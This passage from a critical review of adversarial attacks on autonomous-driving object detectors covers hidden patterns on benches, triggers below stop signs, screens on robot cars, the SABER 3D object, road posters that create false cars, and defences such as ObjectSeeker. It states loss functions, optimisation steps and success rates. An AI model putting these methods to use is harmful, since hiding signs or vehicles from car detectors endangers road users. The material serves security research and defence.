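Li and Shafto had predicted that two-stage detectors would be harder to attack, since the attacker has to change several parts of the loss at once. To hide an object from YOLOv3, their attack lowers only the objectness score. On Faster R-CNN, it targets both the objectness score of the stage that proposes regions and the class score of the stage that classifies them. On Cascade R-CNN, which refines its predictions in several rounds, it targets one objectness loss and three class losses. A pixel change that helps with one target may make another worse.

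RetinaNet does not fit this explanation, because it is a one-stage detector but resisted about as well as the two-stage ones. Li and Shafto credit its focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easily recognised background and more to difficult examples. They did not test this by training the same network with and without focal loss.

The detectors also differ in other ways that the experiment cannot separate. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN all extract image features with the same backbone network, a ResNet-50, combined with a feature pyramid network for objects of different sizes. YOLOv3 uses DarkNet-53 and SSD uses VGG-16. The resistance of the first three could come from their shared backbone rather than from the number of stages or the focal loss. These three are also the most accurate detectors. Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Cascade R-CNN is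 more accurate than Faster R-CNN but slightly easier to attack with a vanishing or mislabelling pattern.

The paper recommends two-stage detectors as a key defence and describes them as more robust than YOLOv3 and SSD against all three attacks. But in its own regressions, Faster R-CNN did no better than YOLOv3 against the untargeted attack. By the estimates above, an attacker who chose the most effective attack for each detector would succeed on about 33% of random pairs with YOLOv3 and 9% with Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN still has a considerable advantage, but the evidence for switching detectors comes from five models, all from 2020 or earlier.

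The resistant detectors also differ in how fast the attack weakens with distance. Li and Shafto measured this most directly in another experiment, where they chose the size and distance of the manipulated area.

### Any region instead of an object

In this experiment, the attacker changed a square next to the target, regardless of its contents. The square's sides measured 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the image's width or height, and the gap between the square and the target measured 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Li and Shafto tested all 16 combinations on 200 photographs each, placing the square left, right, above or below the target. Because they set the size and distance themselves instead of using the object pairs already in the photographs, the results are better evidence that both factors affect whether the attack succeeds.

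When the square's sides were at least half as long as the image's and the gap was 5% or less, the vanishing attack succeeded nearly every time on YOLOv3 and SSD, and the untargeted attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. The log-odds of success for the vanishing attack fell at least twice as steeply with distance on those three detectors as on YOLOv3, so an attacker would gain more on them by changing an object right beside the target.

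Li and Shafto pooled the two experiments to test whether changing a real object works as well as changing a patch of background of the same size and at the same distance. Real objects worked less well in 11 of the 15 combinations. With a real object, the vanishing attack's odds of success were 42% lower on YOLOv3 and 54% lower on Cascade R-CNN. Three combinations showed no clear difference, and in the remaining one, the vanishing attack on SSD, using an object raised the odds by 38%.

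The paper does not explain this result, but the attack's objective may account for it. The vanishing attack removes only the target from the desired list of detections, so a pattern on a bench has to hide the stop sign while the detector still reports a bench. A square of pavement usually contains no detected object, so the optimisation has fewer conflicting demands. In the untargeted attack, the manipulated object is the easiest detection for the pattern to disturb, so the optimisation may raise the loss there without affecting the target.

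The comparison may also reflect how the photographs were selected. Squares were level with the centre of the target, while objects could be anywhere and have any shape. The first experiment also needed photographs with at least two detected objects. The regressions account only for size and distance, so they cannot rule out effects from these other differences.

### How far the results reach beyond the photographs

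These experiments favour the attacker, who knows the detector's internals, changes the image file directly, and optimises a new pattern for each photograph. Each pattern only has to work in that one image. Li and Shafto did not print a pattern, test attackers without access to the detector, or use EOT to make a pattern work from other views.

The attacker also controls more of the image than he would on a street. The optimisation could change everything inside a bench's bounding box, including the pavement visible between its legs and the wall behind it, whereas a printed sticker could change only the surface of the bench.

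The squares in the strongest cases are unrealistically large for most streets. By the calculation used for Lee and Kolter's patch, a square half as wide as the image would be a board 5.8 metres wide, ten metres away. The smallest square, at 10% of the image's width, would be about 1.2 metres wide at the same distance, closer to the size of a bench or a large poster. A bus beside the camera could fill a quarter of the image, but the attacker would have to cover its side with the pattern, and the bus would have to stay next to the target.

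The COCO photographs show kitchens, sports and meals as well as streets, so a random pair from its 80 classes is rarely a roadside pair such as a bench and a stop sign. The paper does not report separate results for road users or traffic signs, and the average rates may be too high or too low for them.

The experiments show that a detector's output for one object can depend heavily on the pixels of another, across five detector designs and many kinds of object. Earlier evidence for this came mostly from one or two detectors with a patch in a fixed place. The experiments do not estimate how often an attack on a street would succeed.

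### Plausible deniability

An attack that hides its purpose also helps an attacker who is caught, because he can plausibly deny any bad intention. This idea is older than attacks on detectors. Li and Shafto cite a 2016 paper by Sharif and colleagues on patterned spectacles that fool face recognition, whose wearer could make the same denial.

Their argument is partly about evidence and partly about law. In their thought experiment, nothing about the pattern on the bench points to the stop sign. They also write that criminal prosecution requires proof of malicious intent, and that established cybersecurity laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act do not explicitly cover attacks on machine learning. They conclude that there is hardly any legal protection against such attacks.

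The claim about evidence holds for someone who only looks at the bench, but an investigator with access to the car's detector could test the pattern's effect. He could take the camera's frames from before the crash, digitally replace the pattern with plain wood, and run the detector on both versions. If the detector misses the stop sign only when the pattern is present, and still detects everything else in the street, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe, since random-noise controls in earlier studies showed that arbitrary patterns away from the target have almost no effect.

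A precise attack would therefore be stronger evidence against its maker than a crude one. A vanishing pattern removes one object and is meant to leave the others alone, which identifies the target. An untargeted pattern disturbs much of the scene and reveals less about what the attacker wanted, but it is more likely to make the car behave as if something were wrong. Li and Shafto do not discuss this kind of reconstruction. It would require the right version of the detector and stored images from the car, and the manufacturer might not have kept either.

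The paper's legal claim about intent is too sweeping. Many legal systems also punish reckless or negligent conduct, and an injured pedestrian can usually claim compensation without proving that anyone meant to hurt him. To escape these consequences, an attacker has to deny knowing that the pattern was dangerous as well as aiming at the sign. Knowledge is harder to deny, because the pattern's maker has to run an optimisation against a detector, and the files on his computer could show which object he was trying to hide. The paper supports its claim with an entry in an online legal dictionary, so the claim is better read as a warning from two researchers in mathematics and computer science than as a legal analysis.

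Deniability also depends on the pattern looking innocent, which the study did not test with people. The 5% limit keeps the object looking normal, but a pattern within that limit is unlikely to survive printing. Without the limit, the optimisation can fill the whole box with garish noise. An attacker therefore has to give up some deniability to make the pattern work on a street. The comparison between objects and regions shows a similar trade-off, since placing the pattern on a real object is easier to deny but usually less effective.

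Li and Shafto mention another way to hide intent that needs no pattern in the street. An attacker inside the system could show the detector a manipulated image and save the original in the logs. Investigators would then find an ordinary photograph of a stop sign and no apparent reason for the detector to have missed it. This would also defeat the reconstruction described above, because the stored frames would not contain the pattern.

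### A board below the stop sign

*Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, which Tao Lin, Lijia Yu and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference the same year, addresses the practical problem that Li and Shafto leave aside. The attacker makes one pattern, called a trigger, for a whole class of objects, here stop signs. The same printed board has to work in images the attacker has not seen.

The trigger sits outside the sign's bounding box, at a position and size calculated from that box, so it grows in the image as the sign does. The paper claims to be the first to attack detectors in this way, but the signboard of Huang, Kong and Lam from 2019 also sat below its target and had the same geometric advantage over a bench.

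The optimisation minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_det + λ₁ · L_FG + λ₂ · L_tv

L_det is the highest product of objectness and class score among all boxes that the detector labels "stop sign", averaged over the training images.

L_FG stands for "feature guidance", the paper's main new idea. To counteract the features of the visible sign, the attacker makes a second copy of each training image with a grey rectangle over the sign. He runs both versions through the detector up to its neck, the part that combines features with different receptive fields before the final layers make their predictions. L_FG is the distance between the two sets of features:

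L_FG = E[ ‖ f(image with trigger) − f(image with sign greyed out) ‖₂ ]

If this distance were zero, the final layers would receive the features of a street without a stop sign and could not detect one. The distance never reaches zero in practice, but the term guides the optimisation in more detail than a single score does.

The last term, L_tv, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother so that a printer can reproduce it and a camera can record it. The training also varies the trigger's noise, contrast, brightness and rotation, as in EOT.

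Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size α, so the pattern can jump back and forth around a good solution. The paper's version, UAPGD, halves the step size when the lowest loss has stopped improving and the loss still fluctuates as much as before.

### Results on photographs and in a simulator

The digital tests used 1,100 COCO photographs with stop signs, 600 to make the trigger and 500 to test it. The success rate is the share of test photographs in which the detector did not find the sign. The table gives each method's best result across the settings that *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* reports.

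| Method | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kolter's method | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with L_det as its loss | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| PGD with L_det and smoothing | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| UAPGD, no feature guidance | 64.8% | 52.6% |
| PGD with feature guidance | 62.6% | 56.4% |
| UAPGD with feature guidance | 66.6% | 58.6% |

Most of the improvement over Lee and Kolter comes from changing the loss and using ordinary PGD, rather than from the paper's two techniques, feature guidance and UAPGD. On YOLOv5, changing the loss alone raised the rate from 6.7% to 32.0%, and ordinary PGD then raised it to 51.0%. Feature guidance and UAPGD together added another 7.6 points on YOLOv5 and 4.4 on YOLOv3. Part of this gain could be luck, because chance alone moves a rate from 500 photographs by about two points in either direction, and the combined method's result was the best of six settings, compared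 with two for ordinary PGD. Feature guidance without UAPGD made no real difference on YOLOv3, and with some settings it lowered the rate.

The table also has no row for photographs without a trigger, so it is unclear how many signs the detectors would have missed anyway. YOLOv5 is very unlikely to have missed many, since it missed only 6.7% even with Lee and Kolter's patch in view. YOLOv3 missed 24.0% with that patch, so ordinary misses could make up a noticeable part of its results.

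The second test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers made new triggers from 242 simulated images of stop signs because the simulator's images differ too much from photographs for the original trigger to work directly. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign with a trigger below it, while YOLOv3 processed nine seconds of video from the car's camera.

Without a trigger, the detector found the sign throughout. With a trigger from ordinary PGD, it missed the sign 37% of the time. Using UAPGD or feature guidance alone raised this to about 46%, and using both raised it to 59%, or 5.3 seconds. The misses were concentrated in the last five seconds, when the car was closest.

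The percentage understates how serious this is, because the detector lost the sign late in the approach, when it had less time to find it again. A system that remembers earlier detections might still stop, but the test cannot show whether it would, because the simulated car did not react to detections. The result also comes from a nine-second approach to a sign of the same kind as those in the training images, and the test compared the board with no board instead of a plain one.

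### The printed trigger

For the physical test, the researchers printed the trigger and fixed it below a real stop sign. They filmed the sign with a camera on a vehicle, from far to near and at angles up to 70 degrees on either side, and recorded the detector's confidence. They compared their trigger with one generated by ordinary PGD and with no trigger.

The trigger was unreliable at long range because it filled too little of the image, and it became more stable as the vehicle came closer. In the simulator, the attack also worked best at close range. Seen from the front, the trigger reduced the detector's confidence to a very low level, but the effect disappeared at about 50 degrees to either side. The trigger made with ordinary PGD was less smooth and much less effective.

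*Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* concludes that the attack can make an autonomous driving system disregard a stop sign, but the test only ran a detector on video of a sign, without a driving system. The paper reports confidence curves but no success rate or number of repeated runs, so the results do not show how reliable the effect is in different weather or at another junction. They are still stronger evidence for a road attack than Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration, because the camera was on a vehicle, the target was a real stop sign, and the researchers varied distance and angle systematically.

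Like the 2019 signboard, the trigger is less deniable than a pattern on a bench, because its position suggests that the sign is the target. The researchers call it inconspicuous but did not test whether road users would notice it. An attacker might accept the lower deniability partly because closeness to the target was one of the most consistent advantages in Li and Shafto's experiments.

### Transformers and newer YOLO versions

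Both studies used detectors that are now old. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Li and Shafto's design, which changes one real object to hide another, on transformer detectors or recent versions of YOLO. The YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 results suggest that a newer version can be somewhat harder to attack, but they cover only two models and one class of object.

Studies of other attacks give conflicting hints about how robust transformers are. *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on a defence, found DETR more robust than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN against three patch attacks. This result may reflect the attacks tested more than the detector's robustness, since Lovisotto and colleagues had almost disabled DETR with a patch optimised directly on the attention scores.

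Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve detection transformers and reports reducing their mAP by a factor of up to 37.79. The attacks perturbed the whole image, so they do not show whether a pattern on one object can hide another. The paper also notes that attacks made on a Faster R-CNN surrogate transfer poorly to transformers. An attacker who does not know which kind of detector a car uses would therefore have trouble choosing a surrogate.

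One way around this is to query the detector itself. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents PatchBandit, a patch attack that needs only the scores a detector returns, and considers YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer YOLOS. The attacker still needs a copy of the detector or some other way to send it images and read its scores.

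## 2023 to 2026: patterns on other vehicles and 3D objects beside the target

From 2023, researchers put patterns on things that move through traffic independently of the target, or on solid objects standing in the street. Li and Shafto's earlier patterns each had to work in only one photograph, and the board below the stop sign was flat and fixed relative to the sign. Hu and colleagues had tested a painted car in a simulator in 2020 and found almost no effect. The newer studies use much more precise calculations of how such an object looks to a car's cameras, and most attack detectors that work in three dimensions.

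### What a solid object changes

As with the patterned bench, the pattern's size relative to the target changes as the car approaches, because an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. Suppose a patterned van is 15 metres ahead of a car and the target sign is 30 metres ahead. After the car drives 10 metres, the van is 5 metres away and the sign is 20 metres away. The van now looks three times as large, but the sign looks only one and a half times as large. The camera's angle to the van also changes, so a pattern on one side may drop out of view.

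Automated vehicles usually have several cameras. The driving dataset nuScenes, which most of these studies use, provides six camera images for each moment, covering 360 degrees around the car. An object near the edge of one image can also appear in the neighboring camera's image, from a slightly different angle. Many detectors also use earlier frames, and a stationary object has to be in the right place in each one.

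Simulations must also model occlusion correctly. A solid object hides what is behind it, and other road users can hide the object. If a simulation draws the object over a target car that should be in front of it, the object covers part of the car that it could never cover on a street, which makes the attack look stronger than it is.

Most of the detectors in these studies are bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors, like PIXOR, but they use camera images. The network computes features for each image and transfers them to a shared grid on the ground. BEVDet does this by estimating how far away each feature is, while in BEVFormer each cell of the grid collects features from the images through attention. Further layers process the grid and predict 3D boxes, each with three numbers for its position, three for its size and one for its heading. A pattern can affect neighbouring objects because its features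 can spread within the camera image and again within the grid, where the cameras' views are combined.

### A screen on a robot car

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, displayed the pattern on a screen carried by another vehicle. Two small robot cars approach an intersection on crossing roads. One has a seven-inch screen on its side, and the other has a camera and a YOLOv5 detector fine-tuned on about 1,800 images. The attacker wants the camera car to mistake a go-straight, turn or pedestrian sign for a stop sign, so that the car with the screen can go first. The attack is indirect, but it aims to make the detector misread the sign rather than miss it.

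The attacker looks for the pattern δ that maximises

O(δ) = E[ p_stop(i) · p_obj(i) · IoU(bᵢ, b_sign) ]

Here p_stop(i) is the probability that box i is a stop sign, p_obj(i) is its objectness, and the last factor is its overlap (IoU) with the real sign's box. The average covers the best-scoring boxes that overlap the sign. Overlap matters because the car with the camera also has a LiDAR and can check whether anything solid stands where the camera reports a sign. A box with a stop-sign probability of 0.9, an objectness of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.2 contributes 0.14. A less certain box that fits the sign better, with values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, contributes 0.45.

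To handle changing distances, Chahe and colleagues sorted their recorded frames into three groups by how far the screen and the sign were from the camera, and optimised one pattern for each group. The screen switches between these patterns according to the camera car's position. For comparison, they optimised a single static pattern on all the frames.

The other difficulty is that a photograph of a screen has different colours and less contrast than the image file. The group photographed many patch-like images on the screen and trained a small network, SIT-Net, to predict how an image file will look when photographed. During optimisation, each candidate pattern passes through SIT-Net before the program pastes it into a frame. Patterns made without this step worked in simulation, but their success rate on the real screen was zero.

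They tested about 1,000 frames per sign and counted a success when the detector reported a stop sign in the sign's place with confidence above 0.5.

| Sign | Switching patterns | Static pattern | Printed pattern | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Pedestrian | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The static pattern achieved at least three quarters of the switching patterns' rate for every sign, so modelling the screen's colours mattered far more than adapting to distance. The experiment has no control with random noise on the screen. This omission matters less than it would in a hiding attack, because noise could plausibly make a detector miss a sign but is unlikely to make it confidently detect a stop sign in the right place.

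The printed patterns failed almost completely. Chahe and colleagues blame the limited range of printable colours available to the optimisation. However, the screen patterns also failed without SIT-Net, and they describe no equivalent of it for paper, so the comparison does not show that printed patterns cannot work.

The group presents the attack as one on the car's decisions, but the success rates are based on video frames, not on how often the camera car gave way. The attacker knew the detector's internals and had recorded both cars and the signs in advance. The patterns also worked outdoors at different times of day, but the group gives no success rates for those tests. A false stop sign is usually less dangerous than a missed one, although a car that stops without reason can be hit from behind.

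### Patches on the road and detectors with LiDAR

A printed pattern hardly changes what a LiDAR measures, so a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data should resist it better than a camera-only detector. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fusion is Not Enough* on six fusion detectors and one camera-only detector, using patches that changed the camera images but not the LiDAR points.

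They first mapped which parts of the image an attacker could use. For this they optimised a pattern p over the whole image together with a mask M, which determines how much of the pattern shows at each point:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

minimise L_adv + λ · L_mask

L_adv is small when the detector gives all objects low scores, and L_mask is small when the mask is mostly closed. The optimisation therefore opens the mask only where the pattern lowers the scores most. Cheng and colleagues call the detector object-sensitive if the mask is on average more than three times as open on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

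Only two of the detectors were globally sensitive. A patch on a static background surface, such as the road or a wall, made these two miss nearby objects and lowered their mAP from 82.4% to 35.3%. The object-sensitive detectors resisted such patches. In one street scene, a patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects, but DeepInteraction, an object-sensitive detector, found every object. To hide an object from DeepInteraction, the attacker had to put the patch on the object itself. Patches placed this way worked on all the detectors and lowered the target's average score from 0.728 to 0.156.

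The missed pedestrians were still in the LiDAR data, so fusion does not guarantee that clean measurements from one sensor will correct errors from another. But most of the detectors were not vulnerable to a patch in the background, which limits the evidence for indirect attacks. The two detectors in the street scene combine sensor data differently. BEVFusion-PKU aligns the camera and LiDAR features in a bird's-eye view before joining them, while DeepInteraction lets them exchange information through attention. This could explain the difference in their results, but comparing two models is not enough to establish that.

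### SABER: one object for every vehicle

*The Meeseeks Mesh* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *SABER*, seeks a single 3D object that hides any vehicle beside it from object detectors. The object starts as a plain cylinder 60 centimetres wide and 2 metres tall, about the size of a person. The optimisation changes its colours and may move each point of its surface by up to 10 centimetres. By default, the object stands 10 centimetres from the vehicle's rear right corner.

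The program uses the object's position and each camera's calibration to calculate how the object looks in all six images. The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss can pass from the detector's output through the images to the object's surface. This was not possible with Hu and colleagues' simulator.

The program checks in two steps whether another road user hides the object. It first tests whether their boxes overlap in the camera image. If they do, it compares their outlines in the view from above to determine whether the road user is in front. An earlier version compared only their nearest distances from the camera, which fails for long vehicles. The nearest corner of a bus may be 8 metres from the camera while the object, 12 metres away, stands in full view beside its rear. If both steps indicate that the object is hidden, a segmentation model traces the road user's outline,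 and the program removes the part of the object behind it.

The optimisation minimises three terms:

L = L_cls + α · L_loc + β · L_sim

- L_cls adds up the detector's scores in the area of the target vehicle.
- L_loc = −|B̂ − B| rewards a large difference between the predicted box B̂ and the true box B.
- L_sim is the cosine similarity between the BEV features with and without the object. Lowering it is meant to disturb the rest of the scene and create false objects there.

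SABER is therefore partly a hiding attack and partly an attack on the whole scene. The third loss term, L_sim, contributed very little. With plain cylinders in the scene, BEVDet's mAP was 26.25%. An object optimised with L_cls alone lowered it to 15.06%, adding L_loc lowered it to 13.11%, and adding L_sim lowered it to 12.98%. The last drop, 0.13 points, is too small to show that L_sim is necessary, although Li and colleagues cite it as proof.

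### SABER compared with a plain object

The group optimised the objects on the 28,130 annotated training frames of nuScenes and tested them on 6,019 others. They also put plain cylinders in the same places, and their success rate uses this control:

success rate = 1 − N_adv / N_plain

N_adv and N_plain are the numbers of vehicles that the detector finds with the optimised and the plain object. A vehicle counts as found if a predicted box of any class reaches a threshold IoU with its true box. If the detector finds 100 vehicles beside plain cylinders and 55 beside optimised ones, the rate is 45%. Vehicles that a plain cylinder already hides do not count as successes, which makes this measure stricter than most in the field. The table gives results with the occlusion check. All four detectors use only cameras when they run, although GeoBEV also used LiDAR data in training.

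| Detector | mAP, plain objects | mAP, optimised objects | Vehicles lost (IoU 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 28.0% | 16.3% | 44.7% |
| BEVDet4D | 29.3% | 18.9% | 44.1% |
| BEVFormer | 35.7% | 20.7% | 32.5% |
| GeoBEV | 39.1% | 22.6% | 44.7% |

Without any added objects, BEVDet's mAP is 30.9%. The plain cylinders lower it by 2.9 points and the optimisation lowers it by another 11.7, so the optimisation accounts for about four fifths of the total drop. The proportion is almost the same for GeoBEV, whose mAP is 43.0% without added objects.

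A separate test rules out added size as the main cause of the attack's effect, although an optimised object can grow by a few centimetres and so hide more of the scene. Optimising only the shape cut BEVDet's mAP from 26.3% to 25.2%. Optimising only the colours, which left the object covering exactly the same pixels as the plain cylinder, cut it to 13.6%. Because the plain cylinders are grey, a control with random colours would still be needed to show that the drop comes from the optimisation and not from colour alone.

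Without the occlusion check, BEVDet lost 61.3% of the vehicles and BEVFormer 46.3%, so a simulation that omits it would overstate the attack on these two models by well over a third. BEVDet4D, which also uses an earlier frame, lost only 32.1% without the check. Li and colleagues attribute this resistance to its use of several frames. With the check, which keeps the images physically plausible, BEVDet4D lost more vehicles, nearly as many as BEVDet.

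A vehicle counted as lost may still have been detected, but in the wrong place. If the detector places a 4.6-metre car 3 metres too far ahead, the IoU is 0.21, which is below the 0.3 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced BEVDet's losses only from 44.7% to 42.5%, so most of the lost vehicles had no box with an IoU of even 0.2. A planner might still react to a box a few metres away, however.

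### How many objects, and how close

These results come from scenes with up to 15 objects, so they do not measure what an attacker could achieve by putting one post beside one car. A test with random positions, run on BEVDet without the occlusion check, comes closer to that case.

| Objects per image | mAP, plain | mAP, optimised | Vehicles lost (IoU 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 24.3% | 17.5% |
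| 3 | 28.1% | 16.1% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 26.3% | 10.9% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 3.4% | 79.3% |

One object at a random place still made the detector stop detecting about one vehicle in six. This is a strong effect for an object that was often far from the target, but the missing occlusion check probably inflates it. With ten objects, detection nearly collapsed, although ten plain cylinders also lowered mAP by about 9 points.

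The number of objects also makes the distance results hard to interpret. An object optimised for a gap of 50 centimetres made BEVDet lose 44.4% of vehicles at that gap, 45.2% at 10 centimetres and 40.4% at 3 metres, and Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is robust to distance. But with up to 15 objects in a scene, one that stands 3 metres from its own car may be right beside another car, which would keep the average high. A test with a single object and a single target would avoid this problem, but the paper does not describe one. In Li and Shafto's experiments, distance weakened the attack much more clearly.

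The target's distance from the camera had a much larger effect. BEVDet lost 36.6% of vehicles within 20 metres, 78.1% of those between 20 and 40 metres, and 92.9% of those between 40 and 60 metres. The nearest vehicles, which a car most urgently needs to see, were the hardest to hide. In the nuScenes metric, half a metre is the largest permitted gap between the predicted and true centres of a car. The group misreads it as distance from the sensor, and so claims a particularly strong effect on cars within half a metre. The low score means that the detector placed few cars that precisely.

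The closest comparison is with Adv3D, an earlier method that inserts two computer-generated cars into the scene to hide real ones. Adv3D lowered BEVDet's overall mAP to 9.7%, compared with 13.0% for SABER without the occlusion check. But inserting the Adv3D cars before their pattern was optimised had already lowered mAP to 17.3%, so the insertion caused more of the drop than the optimised pattern did. Li and colleagues attribute part of this effect to Adv3D's faulty handling of occlusion and perspective. SABER was also more selective. Average precision for cars was similar under both attacks (15.3% with SABER and 17.3% with Adv3D), but for traffic barriers it was 45.1% with SABER and 23.0% with Adv3D.

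An object optimised on one detector also worked on others, especially on related ones. The object made for BEVDet was 87% as effective on BEVDet4D as BEVDet4D's own object, but only a third as effective on BEVFormer as BEVFormer's own. BEVFormer's object was 58% as effective on BEVDet as BEVDet's own. Effectiveness here is the fall in mAP from the level with plain cylinders, so the figures reflect the transfer of the pattern and not just the presence of an obstacle. BEVDet and BEVDet4D share most of their design, and an attacker who does not know which detector a car uses could not rely on having optimised the object on such a similar one.

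Optimising the object for BEVFormer produced textures that resemble pedestrians. Li and colleagues suspect that the detector has learned wrong associations between objects. This would fit the spatial-context explanation, but the textures alone cannot show why the attack works.

### The printed version of SABER

For the physical test, the group kept the cylinder's shape and optimised only its colours. They varied the lighting during training and penalised fine detail. This printable version was almost as effective in simulation, where mAP was 13.7%, compared with 13.0% for the original.

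Lacking a car with six cameras, the researchers put one camera on a tripod and photographed the scene from six positions in turn to imitate the cameras of a stationary car. With the printed object in the scene, BEVDet sometimes placed the target vehicle's box far from the vehicle, sometimes missed the vehicle, and sometimes added false boxes. The effect continued when a vehicle partly covered the object. In one scene, the object disturbed detections in a camera view where it was not visible, which supports the idea that its influence also spreads through the BEV grid.

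Li and colleagues give selected examples but no success rate. They acknowledge that the printed object was weaker than the simulated one, mainly because ink cannot reproduce all the colours of a screen. Turning the object also changed the outcome. In one orientation BEVDet added a second car, and in another it mistook the object for two pedestrians. A car that detects two pedestrians beside a parked vehicle would probably brake, which defeats the purpose of a hiding attack. A vehicle with LiDAR would also measure the cylinder, whatever its colours.

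### Keeping the deception up over time

Studies from 2026 have extended this kind of simulation to LiDAR and to longer histories, but their attacks are direct, because the altered object is also the one to be hidden. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface of a traffic cone so that BEV detectors miss the cone. Their work is relevant to indirect attacks because it shows how much evidence a detector accumulates. The fusion detectors they attacked, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, combine the current LiDAR scan with nine or ten earlier ones, and BEVFormer keeps a memory of earlier BEV grids. If the attacker changes only the current view, the earlier data still contain evidence of the cone.

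As the car moves, its laser beams hit different parts of the cone, so Cui and colleagues calculate the LiDAR points for each earlier scan from the sensor's position at that moment. For BEVFormer, they pass the gradient back through the memory, which also optimises the pattern to mislead the detector in earlier frames. This hid the cone better than an optimisation that used the same earlier images but stopped the gradient at the memory. An object meant to hide its neighbour would also have to mislead the detector across frames, which is probably harder because the neighbour itself stays unchanged in every frame.

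Camouflage on the target vehicle avoids part of this problem because it is visible whenever the painted side is. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that such camouflage lowered the detection score of BEVFormer's base version from 0.618 to 0.191. For LiDAR-only detectors, the clearest physical demonstration with ordinary nearby objects is still the 2021 study in which drones hovered over a car.

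### Road posters that create a car

A pattern on the road can also make a detector report a vehicle that does not exist. This attack needs no target object, so the pattern does not have to suppress the detection of a real one. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, used posters of 2 by 4 metres that resemble the road surface. They trained a generator network to produce images that look like aerial photographs of roads and also trigger a false vehicle detection. They then optimised the poster further for a particular scene.

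In the digital test, the posters lay 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector placed an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table gives the success rates on nuScenes for the versions of the detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Detector | No poster | Random poster | Photograph of a vehicle | Optimised poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
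| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

These controls are better than those in most hiding studies. They show that a flat photograph of a vehicle is almost as effective as the optimised poster against BEVDet4D, while nearly all of the effect against BEVFormer comes from optimisation. On BEVDet, the success rate was 62.6% when the poster was adapted to the scene and 23.4% when it came straight from the generator. An earlier method that optimised the pixels directly reached 91% on BEVDet, but its posters were conspicuous.

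Wang and colleagues counted every box with a confidence above 0.1. This low threshold makes false objects easier to create and real objects harder to hide, so their rates cannot be compared with those of hiding attacks.

They also printed a poster and tested it with a detector trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). Wrinkling or partly covering the poster lowered the rate less than shade did. These results show how often the physical attack worked and under what conditions, which the SABER results do not.

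## Defences built since 2021 and the attacks that tested them

An obvious way to protect a stop sign is to examine its surface for stickers or odd textures, but this cannot catch an indirect attack. Let x be the ordinary camera image, x′ the image with the attacker's pattern in view, and B the region that the sign occupies. The attacker changes no pixel inside B, so any check c that reads only those pixels gives

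c(x′ inside B) = c(x inside B)

A check that accepts ordinary stop signs therefore accepts this one too. A successful hiding attack also stops the detector from drawing a box around the sign, so a check that runs only on detected objects never runs on the sign.

The equation also suggests a remedy, which is to give the detector only the sign's pixels so that a pattern on a bench could not affect it. This is difficult because the locations of the sign and the pattern aren't known in advance.

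Research has concentrated on defending image classifiers, which do not face this problem in the same form. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys of defences, only one of which also covers object detection.

### Hiding half of the image

ObjectSeeker, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, comes close to this remedy by hiding large parts of the image from an existing detector. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

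1. The program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced.
2. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same with the other side. This gives 120 masked images.
3. It also runs the detector on the full image. The resulting boxes are called base boxes.
4. It deletes every box from a masked image if a base box of the same class covers more than 60% of it.
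5. It merges the remaining boxes that largely coincide, and adds the merged boxes to the base boxes.

Suppose a patterned bench stands on the left of the image and a stop sign on the right. Any vertical line between them produces one masked image that contains the sign but none of the pattern. The detector finds the sign in that image as it would without an attack. Because the sign has no base box, step 4 deletes nothing and the sign returns to the output. When there is no attack, step 4 normally uses the sign's base box to remove the duplicates, and the output hardly changes. With the one-stage detector YOLOR, average precision fell from 94.3% to 92.9% on Pascal VOC and from 93.2% to 92.9% on KITTI.

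Neighbouring lines are spaced about 3.2% of the image apart. If a vertical or horizontal gap wider than this separates the pattern from the target, at least one line runs through the gap and leaves the whole target visible. A pattern on the target is much harder to remove, because the mask that hides it also hides part of the target.

### What the certificate promises

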